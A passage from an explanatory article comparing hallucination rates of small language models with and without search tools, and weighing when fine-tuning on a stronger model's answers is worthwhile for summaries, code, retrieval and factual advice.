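| Model | Hallucination rate | Exam without tools | Exam with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 16% | 8.2% | 11.5% |
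| Gemma 4 E4B | 28% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 46% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 16.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 86% | 12.8% | 11.6% |

With tools, the model that guessed least nearly doubled its score, while the one that guessed most did slightly worse. One possible reason, which Jackson and colleagues argue for, is that a model has to detect a gap in its knowledge before it has reason to search. They suggest that models with little knowledge that seldom guess may suit systems that pass questions to outside tools. Six models are too few to establish this explanation. LFM2.5-2.6B gained a good deal despite guessing often, and Liquid AI trained LFM3 specifically to work with tools.

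A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. A model that has never learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and return an answer about the wrong thing. The error is then more convincing because the answer comes with sources.

Even when a search returns good results, the model must still decide how to use them. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, giving Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a search tool did not reduce its wrong answers. Wrong answers fell sharply only after training with the three-way reward, and search then mainly added right answers.

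*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested commercial products built on this principle. It put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve documents before answering. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did on its own, but still on 17% to 33% of the questions. Models have improved greatly since then, so those rates are probably out of date. It may be harder to stop a tool from citing a real case that doesn't support the statement attached to it, and a hurried lawyer who sees the citation has a reason not to look further.

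### Which uses justify the practice

The arithmetic for a particular use depends on what the user can check. Suppose copying a stronger model adds ΔR right answers and ΔW wrong ones per hundred questions. If the user fails to catch a share u of the wrong answers, and each uncaught error does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, then the training pays when

ΔR > u × k × ΔW.

Suppose the training adds 10 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and that an uncaught error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. If checks catch 90% of the errors, the remaining harm equals the good done by 4.5 right answers, and the training is clearly worthwhile. If nobody checks, the harm equals the good done by 45 right answers, and the user would have been better off without the training. This leaves out the time spent on checking, which can be considerable.

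Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers is worthwhile for summaries and translations. These tasks require few stored facts, and imitation improved performance on them in the Berkeley experiments. A reader who doubts a sentence can also compare it with the original text.

Artificial Analysis says that models should never make up facts, but that a coding attempt can be useful even if it might not work. One example question in AA-Omniscience is which type of error JavaScript gives when a program tries to delete a property through the keyword "super". A model that misremembers the answer can find it by running one line of code. DeepSeek's distilled models also made large gains in programming. Copying a stronger model's answers is therefore worthwhile for code with thorough tests, but less so where the tests would miss a mistake, such as an outdated security setting.

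**Answers backed by retrieval.** Here, the value of copying depends on whether the student searches when it should and reports what it finds. The teacher's examples can demonstrate both. A user can open the cited document, but many won't, so u may be much higher in practice than it could be. A developer would do well to measure wrong answers with the search tool switched on, and to include questions the documents don't answer.

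**Unaided factual advice.** Another AA-Omniscience question asks for a Privy Council case from 2020 on remoteness of damage in contract law. Someone without a legal database can't quickly check the case name a model gives. The same is true of a drug dose or a tax threshold when the user asked because they didn't know it. Here u is close to 1, k may be large, and copying adds few new facts to offset the extra errors.

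The experiments by Becker and colleagues allow a rough calculation for this last use. In their biographies, standard SFT gave users nearly three extra false claims for every extra supported one, compared with Recall Rewrite. Standard SFT would therefore be the better choice only if a false claim did less than about 36% as much harm as a true claim does good, after allowing for the errors that readers catch. That might be true for a pub quiz, but hardly for medical or legal advice.
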